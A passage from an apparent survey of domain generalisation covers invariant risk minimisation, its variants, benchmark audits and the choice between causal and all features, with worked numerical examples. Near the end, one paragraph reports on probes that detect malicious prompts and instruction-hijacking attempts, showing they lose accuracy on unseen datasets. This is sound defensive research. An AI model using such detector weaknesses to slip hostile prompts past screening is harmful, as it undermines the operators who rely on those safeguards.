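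The pooled line gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong, so it would be a bad guide to treatment, but its predictions are much more accurate than those from the causal slope. The rule in the last column, 12 + dose − 2 × (average dose), gets both the effect and the predictions right. It uses the hospital's average dose as a stand-in for severity, which works only if doctors everywhere match doses to severity in the same way.

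Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with one input and a hidden confounder whose average differs between environments. Ordinary regression learned the reversed relation, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), V-REx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of the input for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding another variable that contained information about the confounder improved the predictions further.

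On this account, a feature that causes nothing can still help prediction by carrying information about the hidden variable, as sunscreen did about the weather. Reddy and colleagues also argue that good prediction under hidden confounding requires relations specific to each environment, which a method that keeps only invariant relations will discard.

*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of the work at ICLR 2026, compares accuracy in new environments across the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt defined.

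| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Feed-forward network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving to the arguably causal set adds about 2 to 7 points, which is most of the improvement. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by less than 2 points and lowers it slightly for three of the five methods. So the advantage of "all features" over "causal features" seems to come largely from features that may well be causes. Some of these features could help because they stand in for hidden confounders. A simpler explanation is that the short lists of causal features leave out some causes, and these figures can't separate the two.

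In another comparison, an ordinary network scored 80.9% in new environments, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. IRM lost slightly less accuracy than the others when moved to the new environments (2.2 points against 2.8), but it had started at only 67.7%.

### Causes that were unstable

Defending the causal approach in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all features. They checked each feature for concept shift, a change between environments in how the feature relates to the label. Many of the features with the largest concept shift were ones that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many of the non-causal features showed little or no concept shift.

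Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or there were unmeasured confounders, since a true causal mechanism should not change. They also argue that the comparison was bound to favour using all the features, because some of them were both informative and stable.

To show when the result would reverse, they generated data from

y = ax + s·(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r a list of other features and b their weights. The number s is 1 in training. When it stayed at 1, a regression on all the features did better, and when it became −1, a regression on x alone did better.

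This can happen without the effect changing sign. If the features are independent with variance 1, and B is the sum of the squared weights in b, the average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²B with all the features and 1 + s²B with x alone. The two are equal at s = ½, so using x alone is better once the other features have lost more than half their training strength.

However, the equation does not specify that x is a cause and r is not. If the names were swapped, the same arithmetic would show a non-causal feature outperforming the causal ones. The experiment shows only the undisputed point that stable features transfer better than unstable ones.

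The reply also risks making the causal view true by definition. If a large concept shift is enough to show that a feature was misclassified or confounded, no data set could count against the claim that causes transfer. Nastl and Hardt's explanation is instead that causal effects vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. Under either explanation, a developer who picks features by asking what causes the label will end up with some unstable ones. The two sides agree on this, since Nastl and Hardt say that their results leave the theory intact and show that its assumptions rarely hold in such data.

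### Tests that reward the shortcut

Perhaps the tests did not penalise reliance on spurious features enough. Miller and co-workers reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also tend to have higher accuracy on OOD data, and that the relationship across many models is close to a straight line. They called this "accuracy on the line". It is surprising if networks owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts. In that case the line should slope down, because a network that relied more on a shortcut would be more accurate on ordinary test data and less accurate on OOD data.

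Colored MNIST shows what decides the slope. In its pooled training data the digit gives the right label 75% of the time and the colour 85%. Consider models that follow the colour on a share p of the images, chosen at random, and the digit on the rest. If colour is right c% of the time in the test environment, their accuracies in per cent are

training: 75 + 10p
test: 75 + (c − 75)p.

In the actual test environment c is 10, so a model that relies on colour loses 6.5 points at test time for every point it gains in training. If c were 80, it would gain another half a point at test time for every point gained in training. Colour would be less reliable than in training but would still predict the label better than the digit does. A benchmark with c at 80 contains a real shift in a spurious feature, yet models score higher on it by using that feature.

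Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive exact conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. Accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, but most of the leading OOD data sets they audited still show it. In their view, such data sets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations, and good results from ordinary training on them are little evidence of that robustness. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb the usual relations much more severely.

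Average accuracy can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will nearly always find some examples that the better models get wrong by chance, but the paper reports that the groups were also coherent in content. If so, a developer could see overall out-of-distribution accuracy rise with each new model while accuracy on some recognisable kind of input steadily fell.

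Accuracy on the line can also be read as a sign that using every predictive feature is usually the right policy, if most shifts in practice resemble those in the benchmarks. The benchmarks would then be fair tests of ordinary use, but still poor tests of the rare severe shift, which the causal theorem was about. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a result consistent with this. Its method, which tries to separate causes of the label from effects, was only competitive on average across the environments of real data sets, but it beat every method it was compared with in the worst environment.

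### Reweighting instead of discarding

If the relation between causes and label itself differs between environments, a single rule cannot be best in all of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, therefore keep a separate rule for each training environment and use the look of a new environment to decide which rules to trust. Their method works as follows:

1. Train one encoder to extract content that helps predict the label, while removing signs of which environment an image came from. Train another to extract style, meaning whatever does reveal the environment.
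2. Freeze both encoders, and fit a separate classifier on the content for each training environment.
3. In a new environment, collect unlabelled inputs and measure the distance d between the distribution of their styles and that of each training environment.
4. Average the scores of the classifiers from the K nearest environments, with weights proportional to e^(−d/τ), where τ is a constant.

With τ = 1 and three environments at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A camera in a cloudy forest would rely mostly on classifiers from other forests. The style of a single image is never a direct input to a classifier, so the classifier can't use it as a shortcut. The hospital's average dose served a similar purpose in the drug example, since it identified the kind of hospital.

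Jiang and colleagues report that their method is more accurate on satellite images and wildlife photos than the methods they compared it with. It assumes that environments that look alike have similar rules. Two hospitals with the same scanners but different admission policies would violate this assumption. The method also needs many training environments. The error bound they prove includes a term that is, up to a constant factor, (K/E)^(1/D), where E is the number of training environments and D is the number of independent ways in which their styles vary. With K = 3, reducing (K/E)^(1/D) to 0.1 takes 300 environments if D is 2 and 300,000 if D is 5.

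### Which features suit which shift

| What changes in the new environment | What to expect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common each kind of input is | All features win | The chance of each label, given all the features, is the same as before |
| The inputs, by about as much as in training | All features win | Ordinary regression has the best worst case for such shifts |
| The inputs or the effects of the label, severely | Causal features win, if none of the important ones is missing | Only the causal relation survives |
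| A hidden cause of both inputs and label | All features usually win, especially with stand-ins for the hidden cause | The causal features leave out what has changed |
| The way the causes produce the label | Neither set is reliable | The old relation no longer holds, so data from the new environment are needed |

Nastl and Hardt suggest that most of their tasks belong in the top row. Machlanski and colleagues found that some relations changed between environments, which is evidence against this for at least three of the tasks. But the changes were mostly in the supposed causes, which also favours using all the features.

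A developer usually has to judge from outside knowledge which row applies, and choosing causal features may not be enough even when the shift is severe. Nastl and Hardt recount a case from the 1990s in which researchers predicted which patients with pneumonia were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because, as Caruana and co-workers later pointed out, hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. They would not get that care at home, so a model trained on the records would have classed some of the most vulnerable patients as safe to treat there. Dropping asthma from the model would not fix this, since asthma does affect the risk. The model would also have to represent the treatment, and someone would have to know that the treatment was about to change.

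## Why invariance methods often fail to beat ordinary training

In the tabular tests of the last section, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored about 15 points lower in new environments than a network trained in the ordinary way (ERM). Those tasks may have suited ERM because most features stayed useful. But IRM and similar methods can also fail on the problems they were designed for, where one feature is stable and another is not. Theorists have traced these failures to several causes. A better penalty would fix some, but fixing others would require more varied environments or more computing time than anyone has.

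### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave an exact condition for a simple model of the data. (The same three researchers later proposed domain-adjusted regression.) The label is +1 or −1, and each input mixes some invariant features with dₑ spurious ones. The average of each spurious feature is a multiple of the label, and the multiple differs between environments. If the mixture and the representation are linear and the data from E environments are unlimited, then, apart from degenerate cases, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if

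E > dₑ.

To see why this happens, suppose there are two spurious features, pixel colour and background brightness, with the averages below for cats. The averages for dogs have the opposite signs, and every feature has noise of variance 1.

| Environment | Colour | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Test environment | −3 | −1 | −4 |

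Each feature changes between the two training environments, but their sum does not, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. Suppose the data also contain a truly invariant feature that averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. This feature alone gives the right label 84% of the time in every environment. Combined with the sum, it gives the right label 99.9% of the time in training but 1% of the time in the test environment. IRM selects the combination because it has a lower training loss. The sum alone is right 99.8% of the time in training, so it would also beat the invariant feature there.

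A third training environment with averages of 2 and 0 would show that the sum also varies, and no other combination of colour and brightness would pass as invariant. But photos can have hundreds of features that vary between settings, and few developers have hundreds of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

For nonlinear networks, it is possible to construct a rule that looks invariant in training but is not. The construction places a ball around each training environment in the space of spurious features, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The rule uses only invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, as ERM would. With 100 spurious features, one such rule departs from the invariant rule on at most about four training examples in a million, so the difference barely affects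 IRMv1's penalty. In a test environment far enough from the balls, the rule behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious relations have also reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong about 97% of the time.

As with the yellow pixel, this rule goes wrong on inputs that almost never occur in training. The theorem shows that IRM permits the rule, but it does not show that training would find it. A network with a simplicity bias might well not find it, since the network would have to store where the training environments lie. Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM here is best read as a claim about what IRM guarantees.

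### A penalty that misses the shortcut

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that IRMv1 can behave quite differently from IRM even in simple problems. Huh and Baidya explain why in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022).

One of their test problems is a variant of Colored MNIST in which the digit predicts the label 90% of the time. Colour predicts it 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. To keep the arithmetic short, let digit, colour and label each be +1 or −1, use squared error, and consider rules that predict a × digit + b × colour. IRMv1's penalty is then zero when

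average of (prediction²) = average of (prediction × label).

Ignoring colour meets this condition, with a = 0.8. So does a rule with

a = 1/(2c) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4c²),

where c is the correlation between digit and label, here 0.8. That gives a = 0.625 and b = 0.331.

| Rule | Penalty | Average squared error in training | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Digit and colour | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

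The second penalty is zero however often colour matches the label, so adding environments would never reveal the problem. Yet the rule is plainly not invariant. When digit and colour both indicate +1, it predicts 0.96. The average label in that case is 0.95 in the training environment where colour is 80% reliable, but 0 in the test environment. When digit and colour disagree, the prediction at test is too low instead of too high, and the two errors cancel in the average that IRMv1 checks. (The digit still has the larger weight, so in this tiny example the predicted labels stay right 90% of the time and only the confidence is wrong.)

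The extra solution exists only if the digit predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it does so 75% of the time, so the dataset happens to avoid this problem, at least with squared error.

Huh and Baidya propose a different condition, MRI, which requires the average of prediction × label to be the same in every environment. In the example, this means 0.8a + b = 0.8a + 0.6b, which holds only if b is zero, so the predictor cannot use colour. In a similar regression problem, most of their IRMv1 runs did not reach the invariant rule, while MRI reached it from every starting point. They also report near-optimal results for MRI on image problems.

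MRI's guarantee for linear problems still needs more environments than spurious dimensions, so a better penalty does not remove the need for varied data. The guarantee also assumes that labels have the same distribution in every environment, which is false in the example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM. In that example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the variance of Y is four times as large in one environment as in the other. With weight a on X₁ and b on X₂, MRI's condition becomes a + 2b = 0. The best rule that satisfies this condition always predicts zero, so MRI ignores X₁, the cause of Y, on a problem that IRM solves.

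IRMv1, like group DRO, can also fail to distinguish between features when a large network fits every training example exactly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training loss is at most δ, then IRMv1's penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. A network with zero training loss therefore has zero penalty, whatever features it uses.

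Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope for each example before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel. They then extrapolate this penalty beyond the training environments, as risk extrapolation does with the risks. They report that this method consistently beat earlier variants of IRM, including on four image data sets.

With squared error, the new penalty also fails to detect memorising, because the loss has zero slope on every example when a network fits them all exactly. When labels are noisy, the slopes are not zero even for the correct rule, so ordinary noise raises the penalty for that rule.

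### When the invariant feature already fits perfectly

Ahuja and co-workers pointed out in 2021 that invariance can be too weak a requirement for classification when an invariant feature fully determines the label.

Let animal and colour each be +1 or −1, and suppose the animal always determines the label. Consider the rule that answers by the sign of

animal + 0.5 × colour.

In every environment, the animal's contribution to the score is larger than the colour's, so the rule makes no mistakes, however colour and animal are paired. No final step could make fewer mistakes, so judged by errors, the rule satisfies IRM's principle exactly. But if a new camera records a colour value of −4 for a cat, the animal contributes 1 and the colour contributes −2, so the score is −1 and the rule outputs "dog".

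Ahuja and co-workers added an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry less information. If all four pairings are equally common, the sum above takes four values and carries 2 bits, while the animal alone carries 1 bit, so the bottleneck favours the animal. This adds a simplicity bias to an invariance method and, like other simplicity biases, it does not separate equally simple features. If colour also determined the label in every training environment, colour alone would carry 1 bit as well, and neither invariance nor the bottleneck would favour one over the other.

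### Environments that hardly differ

Ten environments are no better than one if nothing relevant changes between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much does change with a separation parameter, γ. They divide an input with d dimensions into k invariant ones and d − k spurious ones. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average of any one spurious feature. If average brightness is 0.2 in one shelter and 0.5 in another, and no other average differs by more, γ is 0.3. (When the difference depends on the invariant features, they take a root mean square over those.)

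In a model where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, γ = 0 means that the multiples are the same in every environment. All the environments then have exactly the same distribution, so comparing them cannot rule out any rule, including rules that use spurious features. More data gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but reveals no differences between environments, so the invariant part cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

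For γ above zero, the same model has a threshold for the number of examples per environment:

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and C depends on matters such as noise. The factor k(d − k) is how many numbers it takes to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A line through the origin in three dimensions takes two angles, for example, and 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. With fewer than half of n* examples, no method can reliably find the invariant part, whatever its computing power. With more than twice n*, some method can.

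Halving γ quadruples the data needed. If the threshold is 1,000 examples per environment at γ = 0.4, it is 4,000 at γ = 0.2 and 16,000 at γ = 0.1. Doubling the number of environments halves the threshold for each but leaves the total unchanged. A developer with twenty similar hospitals would often do better to find one unusual hospital than to collect more scans from the twenty.

The threshold formula assumes that every spurious direction varies between environments. A large γ doesn't guarantee this, since it could come from one feature that changes a lot while the rest stay fixed. Varying every spurious direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which is Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition again. With d = 20 dimensions, of which k = 4 are invariant, that is 17 environments.

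In their artificial data, Zhou and colleagues correctly identified 20% of the invariant features with γ at 0.1 and 100% with γ at 0.6. Their results on image benchmarks are harder to interpret. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| Celebrity photos | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
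| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

Both methods did better on the more diverse data, but on the two photo collections IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2. There, "high diversity" meant removing the spurious bias that the training environments shared, which also helps ordinary training. The low-diversity version of Colored MNIST had γ = 0, so comparing environments could not have revealed the spurious feature. IRM still led by 7 points on that version, so something other than invariance must explain its lead there.

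### Limits of computation

Sometimes the data do determine the invariant features, but finding them is hard. A learner could try every set of candidate features and keep the best. A computer can quickly check all 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000, which is too many to check.

Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction, which exhaustive search can find from a manageable number of examples. They prove that any fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, that found the direction from the same data would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. The construction needs only two environments, and γ need not be small, so more diverse data would not necessarily help.

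The unproven assumption is, roughly, that one can quickly generate data containing a predictive combination of a few features that no fast algorithm can find. The planted clique problem motivates it. In that problem, each pair of people in a random network are friends with probability one half, except that the members of a small, secretly chosen group are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a fast way to find the group if it is much smaller than the square root of the number of people. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows if planted clique is hard, so it could be false even then.

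The result also concerns the worst case, which ordinary photos may not resemble. On artificial data that loosely imitate the hard problems, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Computational difficulty is therefore a plausible reason for some failures, but no one has shown that it explains the results on real benchmarks.

### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

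In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that used one protocol to compare methods for generalising to new environments. They found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training, matched or beat many specialised methods. The gains reported earlier for such methods had often come from differences in tuning and evaluation.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, giving every method the same data splits, starting networks and amount of tuning. The table compares ERM with the best of eight specialised methods on environments left out of training. The last column shows results for a network trained directly on the left-out environment.

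| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Methods above ERM | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 7 of 8 | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 5 of 8 | 92.8% |
| Motor faults at a new speed | 69.9% | 78.2% | 7 of 8 | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new data set | 65.6% | 66.6% | 4 of 8 | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That fits the second and fourth rows of the table, but the 8-point gain on motor faults is not small. The stronger finding is that no method was reliably good. The best method on kitchens was the worst on motors, where it fell below ERM. Each row shows the best of eight methods, picked using the test results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand could not have counted on these gains. On the second task, the 2-point gain was also about as large as the variation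 between random seeds.

This is only indirect evidence about IRM, which was not among the eight methods. Most of them address the balance between kinds of input. One uses adversarial training to make the representation look the same in every environment, which is a different kind of invariance from IRM's. That method beat ERM by 0.5 to 3.2 points.

Broader training data made a much larger difference on one task. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, scored 91.1% on recognising actions by humans, animals and cartoons without any training on the task. On the kitchen videos, its best score was 33.0%, far below ERM's. Varied pretraining seems to help most when it has already covered the kind of change being tested.

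In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including attempts to hijack a language model's instructions. The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's internal activity, trained on 18 data sets. On new examples from the same data sets, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the chance that it ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one. When each data set in turn was left out of training and used for testing, the score fell to 0.912, and seven standard fixes did little to close the gap.

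| Fix | Change in accuracy on left-out data sets (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide which data set a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Giving small data sets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, more gently | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Removing features that act as shortcuts (another model) | +0.7 |

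None of the fixes in the table comes close to solving the problem. However, the changes are measured in accuracy and the gap in AUC, so the figures are not directly comparable. Fomin also did not tune the fixes exhaustively, and they did not include IRM or Group DRO.

A likely reason is that six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising the data set often reveals the label. Removing the directions that identify a data set raised accuracy on one collection of attacks by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about malice. IRM would also have difficulty here. The best final classifier always predicts "malicious" in an environment with only malicious prompts and "harmless" in one with only harmless prompts. The same classifier can be best in both only if the representation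 already separates the classes perfectly.

### Choosing a model without test data

The developer has to choose the strength of an invariance penalty, such as λ in IRMv1, without labels from the new environment, and this choice can determine whether the method beats ordinary training. In the original Colored MNIST, for example, it can determine whether the model learns a rule that follows colour or one that follows the digit.

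| What the developer compares | Colour rule | Digit rule | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from all training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Accuracy in the worse training environment | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| Average accuracy on a training environment left out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Difference in accuracy between training environments | 10 points | 0 points | Digit |
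| Accuracy in the test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

Validation on held-out training data usually favours models that rely on the shortcut. Tuning IRM's penalty weight λ this way therefore favours a value near zero, which effectively turns IRM into ERM. This may explain some of the ties in benchmarks. Dong and colleagues chose all their models by validation on the training environments. A fair comparison without test data requires this, but it disadvantages any method that trades training accuracy for stability.

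Tuning on the test environment has the opposite fault because it uses labels that a real developer would not have. Any advantage may then come from those labels rather than the method. Choosing the model whose performance differs least between environments avoids using these labels, but random guessing also performs equally in every environment. The developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference, which is the original problem in another form.

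A developer could settle the choice with a small labelled set in which the spurious relation does not hold. But the developer could also use that set to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, which did about as well as more elaborate methods on Waterbirds.

### When invariance methods help

Defenders of these methods can fairly say that much of this evidence concerns particular penalties and benchmarks. MRI, for instance, removes a known defect of IRMv1. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks do not penalise shortcuts enough to reward a method for avoiding them. Zhou and colleagues add that these methods are poorly suited to collections like DomainBed's, where environments often differ in many subtle ways. In Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and the celebrity photos, by contrast, a few strong spurious signals vary.

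These replies explain why the methods might lose on such tests, but they do not show that the methods would win elsewhere. Together with the theorems, they suggest that an invariance method has a good chance of beating ERM when these conditions hold:

- The shortcut fits the pooled training data better than the intended rule, or about as well, and it fails badly in the new environment.
- The shortcut's relation to the label changes clearly between training environments, and there are more environments than independent spurious signals.
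- Every environment contains examples of every label.
- The relation that the method holds fixed really is stable. V-REx needs equal noise, for example, and MRI needs equal label distributions.
- There are enough examples for the size of the differences, and the network does not simply memorise them.
- The developer has some way to choose the strength of the penalty other than accuracy on the training environments.

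Developers can check part of this list before training. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and subtracting the lowest value from the highest. In Colored MNIST, the digit's correlation is 0.5 in both training environments, while colour's is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, so the difference is 0 for the digit and 0.2 for colour. For photos, developers can apply the same check to the features of a network trained with ERM. If all the differences are small, collecting new and unusual environments will probably help more than changing the objective. A small difference does not mean a feature is safe, though, since a spurious relation may also hold in every environment collected so far.
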